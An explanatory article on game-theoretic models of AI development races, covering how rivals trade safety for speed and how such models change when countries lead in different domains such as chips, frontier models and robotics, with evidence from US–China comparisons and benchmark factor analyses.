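# AI race models when rivals lead in different domains

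## The standard AI race model and what it predicts

An AI race model is a mathematical description of rivals, usually companies or states, that compete to build a powerful AI system first and can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Researchers use these models to work out when competition pushes developers to neglect safety and what might lead them to slow down. Most models represent each rival's capability as a single number. In practice, rivals compete in several domains, such as frontier models, chips, cyber operations and robotics, and one can lead in one domain and trail in another. The single-number models are still the place to start, because any account of competition across several domains has to borrow most of its parts from them.

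The models belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much a player values each outcome. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, although one friend always ends up at the shop they like less. In race models, the equilibrium is often not what the players would choose if they could decide jointly.

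### Capability minus safety

Much of the later work starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Racing to the Precipice* presented it in 2013 as a Future of Humanity Institute technical report, and a journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful and transformative. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The safety level is the probability that the team's project does not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome.

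A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. If a rival wins without a disaster, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the model with firms as the players in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, where e = 0.4 means that a firm regards another firm's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that e could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they leave that case out.

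Because a team's score is its capability minus its safety, adding one unit of safety always lowers the score as much as losing one unit of capability. How much a team can gain by skimping on safety therefore depends on how widely capabilities differ. Each team's capability is an independent random draw, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Dropping precautions can decide the race when µ is small, because the teams are so alike, but it helps little when µ is large, because capability usually decides the winner.

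### The leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ. The best it can do by contending is to win with safety just under that figure, and since success pays 1 and disaster pays nothing, s − Δ is also (almost exactly) its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). So the follower contends only if

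s − Δ > s(1 − e), which rearranges to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without provoking a challenge, but it would lose the race if it took more. Its equilibrium safety is therefore Δ/e, or full safety of 1 when the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e.

If the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Suppose the leader starts at full safety, and the follower sees that it can win with safety just under 0.6. The leader cuts its precautions slightly to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and so on until the follower has no precautions left and the leader is at 0.4. In this race to the bottom, each cut is a sensible response to the last, but together they produce a high chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through gradual cuts like these, although the model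 itself doesn't include time and gives only the end point.

With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The follower now stops cutting safety at 0.4, because winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The payoffs are 0.8 for the leader and 0.4 for the follower. If both teams had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. The race leaves both teams worse off, but neither can do better by changing its safety level alone.

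A wider gap makes the race safer in this model, but not in every model of this kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, whether a laggard holds back from a risky technology depends on how hostile the rivals are.

Enmity is the easiest part of the formula for policy to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, a promise by each firm to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Such a promise narrows the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect in the equations as reducing enmity. If every firm pledges half of the prize to causes that all of them value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the case above, with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 1, that pledge would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

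### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The Δ/e result assumes that every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They think the second case is close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution.

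An ignorant team chooses its safety level, s, by weighing average outcomes. If it lowers s a little, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra chance of winning is worth s × e, where s is the chance of avoiding disaster and e is the difference in value between a safe win and a safe loss. Lowering s also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which for n equal teams is one case in n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en). For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

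A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in the same example. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win without taking chances. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the risk is 67%. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, which also averages one third, so the risk is again 67%.

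The published formulas give these risks for a few other settings:

| Teams, enmity and range of capability | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The two-team example with e = 1 and µ = 1 shows how information can reduce safety. A team that knows nothing about capabilities always chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/2, which is at most 0.5, so this knowledge never makes a team more careful. With public information, the leader chooses more than 0.5 only when the capability gap is larger than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of draws. In the rest, the teams learn that the race is close and cut safety further than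 they would have without the information.

When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When they are public, a runner-up close to the leader is enough to produce a reckless winner. As the capability range µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks like 1/µⁿ, while the chance of a close second shrinks only like 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous at µ = 2 in the table. The last row shows the reverse at low enmity and a narrow range, because even a modest known lead is then enough for full safety. Adding teams raises the risk in most settings, but lowers it when information is private and the capability range is wide, because a weak winner becomes less likely.

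### Adding luck

In the original model the highest score wins for certain. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuild the model for two states with room for chance. They use a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the efforts of both. A state with score k₁ facing a state with score k₂ wins with probability

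exp(d·k₁) / (exp(d·k₁) + exp(d·k₂)),

where d is the decisiveness of the race. With a score lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if d = 1, 65% if d = 6 and 99% if d = 50. As d grows without limit, the formula turns back into the rule that the highest score wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recover the leader's safety of Δ/e. They also give the follower's safety, (1 − e)Δ/e, which is the level at which the follower's score just matches the leader's and keeps the leader from relaxing.

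Luck mostly makes the race safer. If a small sacrifice of safety barely changes the odds of winning, few states will make it, and as decisiveness approaches zero both states choose full safety. With luck included, ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In one example with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous once decisiveness exceeds about 6. The 2013 report's warning about public knowledge therefore holds for races in which a slight edge in performance nearly guarantees victory, and is not a general case for secrecy.

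Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the theory to historical races. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would take. The United States spent far more on speed, and later went ahead with the Trinity test although Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The missile race of the 1950s is their example of private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak tests of it, because nobody measured decisiveness at the time and the researchers infer it from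 how sure officials and scientists sounded.

The same paper drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's trials are dangerous too, each state's caution slows only itself but makes both safer, and the race becomes more dangerous the more overall safety depends on the eventual loser.

### Firms, resources and the size of the market

The models so far fix each rival's capability and let it choose only how careful to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while putting more into safety delays arrival but lowers the risk of what the paper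 calls doom. The trade-off is familiar, but the paper places it in a market, where a government could change the number of firms and the resources of each.

In the standard model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to put a larger share of them into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom given that it arrives is higher. Competition among many firms usually serves customers well, but in this model it reduces safety.

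A second result is that the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI, including the risk of doom, becomes negative when the market exceeds a critical size, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so when other firms are racing, it may as well join them and hope to win. Below the critical size, the expected value is positive.

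Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 1, doom is worth −2 to every firm, and whichever firm reaches AGI first has a 40% chance of causing doom. Reaching AGI first is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse for a firm than nobody building it. But if a firm stays out while a rival goes ahead, its expected payoff is −0.8. If it enters with an even chance of winning, and its entry doesn't change the risk of doom, its expected payoff is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Entering is therefore the better choice, although every firm would prefer that none had entered.

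This could also explain why executives who warn about AI in public keep building it, and why some of them ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out, in the Harris School of Public Policy article, that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. This explanation fits the behaviour but does not rule out others, such as a wish for rules that burden smaller competitors more.

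More computing power and other resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power without considering the number of competitors could therefore raise the risk it wants to lower. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, commitment devices, rules on resources and cautious public entry into the race can each help in some environments.

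*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of these effects with a calibrated model of three labs, each of which decides what share of its computing power goes into capability research. In the baseline, the labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the labs all adopted the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4%. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, without limiting speed, would lower the probability only to about 54%.

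Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that labs race that hard, but it does show how much a common limit on speed could change if they do. Gan also reports that if the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

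### What the single number does

The capability number summarizes many things, and papers define it differently. In the restatement by Bova and colleagues, it is how fast a firm could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that national income and military spending determine it. Roussel and colleagues, whose players are two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, combine computing power, research progress and national income into one capability gap. Gan uses an index that runs from 0 to 1 between two milestones. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speed, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' totals.

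These models give each of two rivals a single number for capability, so one rival always leads unless the numbers are exactly equal. The derivation of Δ/e depends on this ranking. The follower is behind in the only respect that counts and can catch up only by giving up safety. It has no lead in another area that it could protect, trade on or use to close the gap. The leader has only one threat to deter.

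The distance between rivals is also a single number. The leader's safety depends only on Δ and e, whatever the lead consists of. When e = 1, a lead of 0.4 results in a 60% risk whether it comes from better chips or better researchers. Because the gap is a single number, Roussel and colleagues can draw their results as a map with the capability gap along one side and the harm from losing control of AI along the other. The region where both states race is most prominent near a gap of zero, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

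Finally, the model can represent a close race only as a near tie in total capability. With enmity e = 1, a gap of 0.05 means a 95% risk of disaster, and as the gap closes, the leader's safety falls to zero at any positive level of enmity. This is a reasonable warning for two teams that really are alike. But a state with excellent chips and mediocre models might have the same total as a state with mediocre chips and excellent models, and the formula would then treat the two as identical.

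## What changes when capability is a list of numbers

A domain is any area in which it makes sense to compare capability separately, such as frontier models (A) or robotics (B). Suppose one state has a capability of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, while its rival has 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. Each state's capability profile is a list with one number for each domain. The first state leads by 0.4 in A and the second leads by 0.3 in B, but the two lists alone don't determine which state is ahead overall.

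The choice of domains is a modelling decision. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, separates frontier models from the cloud computing they run on and finds that the two layers differ in how concentrated they are.

### Profiles have only a partial order

One profile is clearly higher than another if it is at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. So (0.9, 0.5) is clearly higher than (0.8, 0.4), but neither (0.9, 0.5) nor (0.5, 0.8) is clearly higher than the other. Rivals have aligned leads if one is ahead in every domain, and opposed leads if each is ahead in at least one. If a separate fair coin toss decided the leader in each domain, leads would be opposed in half of all cases with two domains and in seven-eighths of cases with four. Real domains draw on the same money and talent, so leads probably align more often than that.

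Anyone who wants a ranking has to supply weights. If domain A has weight w and domain B has the rest, the first state's weighted lead is

0.4w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.7w − 0.3,

which is positive when w is above 3/7, or about 43%. A government that puts 60% of the weight on A will see the first state ahead by 0.12. A government that puts 30% on A will see the second state ahead by 0.09. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so each rival can sincerely believe that it leads. The standard result with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety is Δ/e, needs the two sides to agree on who is behind.

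*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives a military example, in which language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. According to the paper, Alpha might therefore prefer nuclear escalation and Beta a conventional war. One status display in the game shows Alpha's fighting power as 0.57 in conventional forces and 0.48 in nuclear forces, and Beta's as 0.88 and 0.36. Adding each state's two figures would give 1.05 for Alpha and 1.24 for Beta, which would hide Alpha's nuclear lead and make it look simply behind.

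The same thing happens to the two profiles above, which total 1.4 and 1.3. One rival leads by 0.4 in one domain and the other leads by 0.3 in the other, but the totals show only a net lead of 0.1. A rival ahead by 0.05 in both domains would have the same net lead.

The difference may matter for safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as rivals' technologies become more correlated. Correlated technologies are not quite the same as similar profiles, but two rivals with nearly equal strengths in every domain are plausibly building more similar systems than rivals that lead in different domains.

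A modeller who replaces the single capability number with a list of numbers must also specify how a lead in one domain converts into a lead in another, how wins and losses across domains determine payoffs, and which domains can cause a disaster for everyone.

### The conversion rate

The conversion rate, γ, is how much capability a lead of 1 in one domain adds to another each year. At γ = 0 the domains are separate races. A country with plenty of advanced AI chips but too little electricity is near this extreme. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, notes that strength in these chips may support growth for a time, until power or water limits it.

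At the other extreme, a lead in one domain spreads to another almost at once. A developer whose general model becomes better at programming also has a better tool for finding software flaws, so a lead in frontier models can quickly become a lead in cyber operations.

A short calculation covers the cases in between. It is a small extension of the race models, not a published result. One rival leads by a in domain A and the other leads by b in domain B. The A leader gains γa a year in B, so it draws level there after

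T = b/(γa) years.

With a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and γ = 0.25, the gap in B closes by 0.1 a year and the A leader catches up after three years. At γ = 0.05, catching up would take 15 years. In a race that ends within five years, the A leader catches up only if γ is at least 0.15.

The formula assumes that the lead in A stays constant and that the rival does not respond. This flatters the A leader, because the rival's lead in B may convert as well. Suppose that both leads convert at the same rate. The lead in A then shrinks by γb a year while the lead in B shrinks by γa, and the overtaking time becomes

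T = ln((a + b)/(a − b))/(2γ),

provided that a is larger than b. With the same numbers, the A leader catches up after about 3.9 years, and by then its own lead in A has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.26. If the two leads start out equal, nobody overtakes anybody, and both leads fade towards zero.

The literature has parameters similar to γ, but they measure slightly different things. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, model technologies whose knowledge grows faster when the technologies they draw on are growing. In their two-technology example, research effort grows at 2% in one and 5% in the other. If each technology uses only its own knowledge, knowledge grows at those same rates. If each draws half of its knowledge from the other, knowledge grows at 2.75% and 4.25% instead. By their formula, doubling the growth of effort in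 the slower technology to 4% then raises knowledge growth in the faster one from 4.25% to 4.75%.

Pichler and colleagues do not include rivals in their model, so it does not distinguish who holds the knowledge. In a race this matters, because a discovery in A that helps both rivals equally in B leaves the gap in B unchanged, even if a lot of knowledge has moved between domains. The conversion rate should therefore count only the benefit that the leader keeps to itself.

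*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) does include rivals in its model. Each developer has a list of K capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, and investment aimed at one can also raise the others. In one numerical example, a developer's investment raises its target capability fifteen times as much as it raises the other one. A developer's existing lead in one capability does not by itself raise another, whereas with γ it would.

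### The prize rule

A race across several domains can end in a split outcome, in which each rival wins at least one domain. The prize rule sets the payoffs according to who wins which domains. On the standard model's scale, a side gets 1 if it wins everything safely and 1 − e if the other side does. A split outcome is worth 1 − m, where m is the split loss.

If m = 0, winning one domain gives a rival everything it wants. A government that mainly wants to avoid coercion might be close to this if it controls a supply of chips that the other side cannot replace. If m = e, a split is as bad as losing everything. An army that wants autonomous drones may need good models, secure chips and reliable robotics, and may get little from only two of the three.

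Clark and Konrad (2006), in *Fragmented property rights and R&D competition*, study a case that starts at this second extreme. Two firms compete in parallel contests for patents, and a new product needs all of them. A firm that wins every patent earns the whole monopoly profit. If the patents are split, neither firm can make the product without a deal, so they bargain and share the profit equally. The shares are equal even if one firm holds five patents and the other holds one, because a single patent is enough to block production. If losing every patent is worth 0 and winning them all is worth 1, bargaining reduces the split loss from 1 to 0.5. Rival states, which lack a common court, may find such a bargain harder to reach than two firms would.

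*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) allows a much wider family of rules. A player who wins k of n contests receives a share v(k) of the prize. The prize may go entirely to the player with the majority, be divided in proportion to wins, or be divided equally unless somebody wins by a clear margin. The two shares always add up to 1, and the same number of wins earns either player the same share. With two domains, these conditions mean that each player must receive half if each wins one. The split loss can take another value only if a split creates or destroys something of value, or if one domain counts for more than the other. Both seem likely between states. A split might create value by protecting each side from domination, or destroy it by leaving each with half of a system that works only as a whole.

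### Where the shared hazard comes from

A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that one rival creates and all of them bear. When capability is a single number, the hazard can only come from the one domain in which the rivals compete. With a list of numbers, the modeller has to specify which domains produce it.

At one extreme, only a single domain could cause a disaster. If that disaster is losing control of a frontier model, a rival can be careless in its robotics programme without putting the whole world at risk. At the other extreme, every domain could cause one, whether through a runaway model, a cyber weapon that spreads beyond its target or a malfunctioning fleet of autonomous weapons. Avoiding disaster then depends on the precautions of whoever wins each domain, and the winners may be different rivals.

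Some risks are not shared. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a repeated race in which companies choose safe or unsafe development each round, and unsafe choices build up risk only for the company that made them. A warehouse robot whose failures ruin only its maker would fit this model. In such a domain, rivals have much less reason to worry about each other's carelessness.

Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model both depend on the same capability index. If each domain had its own number, the two hazards could depend on different domains. Step hazard might come mainly from frontier models, while state hazard might be greater in cyber operations or robotics, where the systems act on the world.

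Danger is also harder to measure when capability spans several domains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* bases it on how far the more capable of two firms is past a safety threshold. For rivals with profiles (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), the highest level in each domain is (0.9, 0.8), which neither rival has. Those combined levels are the right measure if either capability is dangerous by itself, but they overstate the danger if a disaster requires one rival to have both. In that second case, a merger or an exchange of technology, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce enmity, would also create the dangerous combination for the first time.

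### When one number is enough

The single-number model still works well if conversion is nearly complete before the race ends. In the calculation above with equal conversion in both directions, the rival with the larger lead always ends up ahead in both domains, so a net lead of 0.1 correctly identifies the eventual leader.

A single number also works if both sides accept fixed weights and care only about the weighted total. A government contract with a published scoring formula might come close. Leaderboards fit less well than they seem to, even though Raman and colleagues give all developers the same weights. In their model, a developer's payoff rises with its chance of winning a comparison in each category, and that chance cannot exceed 100%, however large the lead. With the usual logistic formula and two equally weighted categories, a developer that is 4 points ahead in one category and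 3 behind in the other wins about 51% of comparisons. A developer with the same net lead of 1 point, but that is 1 point ahead in the first category and level in the second, wins about 62%.

Finally, a single domain may decide the race. If the first state to build AGI gains a decisive advantage over all others, chips and electricity matter only as means to building it, and a lead in robotics hardly matters. Arguments for racing commonly assume that the first state would gain such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges this assumption. A reader who accepts it can still treat capability as a single number that measures progress towards AGI.

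### What published models include

Nearly all existing AI race models include a shared hazard, but they have only one domain, so they cannot represent conversion between domains or split outcomes. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and both firms face a common disaster risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety. In the models that *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) summarises, companies race to deploy a product "in some domain X", one domain at a time. Roussel and colleagues list seven ways to extend their model, including more players and a race that unfolds over time, but none divides capability into domains.

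*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) does place developers on a two-dimensional plane, but its dimensions are performance and safety, so it has only one kind of capability. Models with several contests or capabilities come from other fields and leave out disasters:

| Model | Conversion between domains | Prize rule over several domains | Shared hazard | Safety or speed choice |
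|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Safety level |
| Roussel and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Race or pause |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No | No | Yes | Speed only |
| Gan | No | No | Yes | Speed only |
| Raman and colleagues | From investment, not from leads | Fixed weights | No | No |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Many possible rules | No | No |
| Clark and Konrad | No | All, or an equal share | No | No |
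| Pichler and colleagues | Yes, but without rivals | No | No | No |

A search of arXiv and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no published model with all four of these features: rivals can convert capability in one domain into capability in another, the prize depends on several domains, the shared hazard arises in particular domains, and rivals choose their safety levels. The search was not exhaustive, so such a model may exist.

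## How far real AI leads differ by domain and convert into one another

The United States and China lead in different areas of AI. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former US defence official Colin Kahl divides their competition into frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards other countries adopt, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area need not carry over to the others, so Kahl thinks each country could end up ahead in different areas, which he calls "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

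Kahl and Jim Mitre had already made a related argument in 2025 in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which describes five races. Four are races to innovate, to bring AI into military and intelligence work, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which isn't a domain like the others because neither side gains by winning it. Kahl and Mitre judge that the United States is narrowly ahead in innovation and in a weaker position elsewhere.

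### Where each country leads

Later assessments quantify some of these leads. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares China with a bloc of the United States and its partners across eight layers, from raw materials to applications. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compares China and the United States on seven dimensions, including energy, finance and military use. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far models with downloadable parameters trail the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese and the strongest closed model is American, this gap is also a rough estimate of how far China trails the United States.

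| Domain | Who is ahead | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | Best Chinese open-weight model about 3 months behind | Raschka |
| AI computing power | United States | US firms control about 70% of the world total, Chinese firms about 10% | Kahl |
| Data-centre capacity | United States | 53.7 gigawatts against 31.9 | JPMorganChase |
| Advanced chip production | US partners | Taiwan's TSMC has over 11 times the capacity of Huawei and SMIC | Rhodium Group |
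| Electricity for data centres | China | Enough for 280 gigawatts by 2030, more than double the US projection | Rhodium Group |
| Critical materials | China | Leading refiner of 19 out of 20 | Rhodium Group |
| Industrial robots | China | Installs more than any other country | Kahl and Mitre |
| Worldwide use of models | Roughly level | Downloads of Chinese and US models reached parity in 2025 | JPMorganChase |

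It is clearer who leads in each domain than by how much. The United States has seven times as much computing power as China according to Kahl's shares, but only 1.7 times as much capacity according to the data-centre figures. Capacity in gigawatts doesn't reflect the quality of the chips, and JPMorganChase cites estimates that up to 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle because advanced servers are scarce. According to Rhodium Group, US firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025.

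A country's position can also vary within some domains. China is far behind in the most advanced chips, but its share of world production of older chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025. A single humanoid robot may need around a thousand of these older chips. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, although American closed models lead overall.

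The result also depends on who counts as a rival. Rhodium Group includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union on the American side, and they hold many of that side's strengths in chips. The United States alone would compare less favourably, especially in power equipment, raw materials and devices.

JPMorganChase concludes that the United States keeps a meaningful overall lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people assume. Its scorecard is based on qualitative judgements, so the overall verdict depends on how the bank weighs the dimensions. Adoption is especially hard to score. China's government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027, but this target has no precise definition and is weak evidence of how much firms already use AI.

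### Open models trail by different amounts

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models offer more precise evidence, because researchers can run the same tests on both. Raschka measures the lag by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

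The lag looks longer in cyber operations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open and closed models on a cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Comparing a three-month general lag with a six- or seven-month cyber lag exaggerates the difference, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the cyber estimate and the two figures use different indices. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index from January to May 2026. By that measure, the cyber lag is two or three months longer, though the two estimates still cover different dates.

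The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cleaner test by giving the same models two kinds of cyber work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-range planning.

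Other measurements fall in a similar range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of furniture assembly. But the choice of test can matter as much as the domain. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because open developers tune their models more closely to tests they can see.

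The closed models lead in all these comparisons, though by different amounts, so the leads are aligned. If cost counts as a domain, the leads become opposed. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The lower cost may matter more than a few months' lead in capability to a government with millions of routine tasks, or to a firm that wants to run a model on its own machines.

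A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the gap unless the speed of progress is known. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to about 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If closed models started to gain 4 points a month and the lag stayed the same, the gap would double to 16 points.

### Benchmark scores mostly move together

The strongest evidence against the view that AI models have many separate capabilities comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, a single number describes a model well.

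Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared across the benchmarks, and the rule Zhu had chosen in advance did not support a second. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of total variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, with up to three factors stronger than chance would produce.

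The extreme estimates are further apart. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a much broader set of benchmarks and gives about half. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors using 44 benchmarks and a more permissive rule.

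Part of the general factor reflects the passage of time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the trend associated with release dates, the leading factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero.

Rivals in a race compete at the same time, so the relevant correlation between skills is the one among models from the same period, which can be lower than the correlation across several years. Suppose that each of two skills is the sum of general ability and a separate, independent part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 across several years of models, the two skills have a correlation of 9/10, or 0.9. If general ability has a variance of only 1 among models from a single season, the correlation among those models is 1/2, even though each skill depends on general ability in the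 same way. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own correlations depend on the range of models that people chose to test.

The second factor is weaker and harder to interpret, and it is only borderline significant in Epoch AI's data. Models high on this factor are good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models are at one end, while GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o are at the other, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. When Zhu forces the analysis to produce three factors, the benchmarks for professional and agentic work similarly group together. The three factors are strongly correlated, so they look more like variations on general capability than independent skills.

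The extra factors improve score predictions slightly. When Zhu held back a professional or agentic benchmark, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores, and three factors explained 81%. But the average did better than the three factors when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well.

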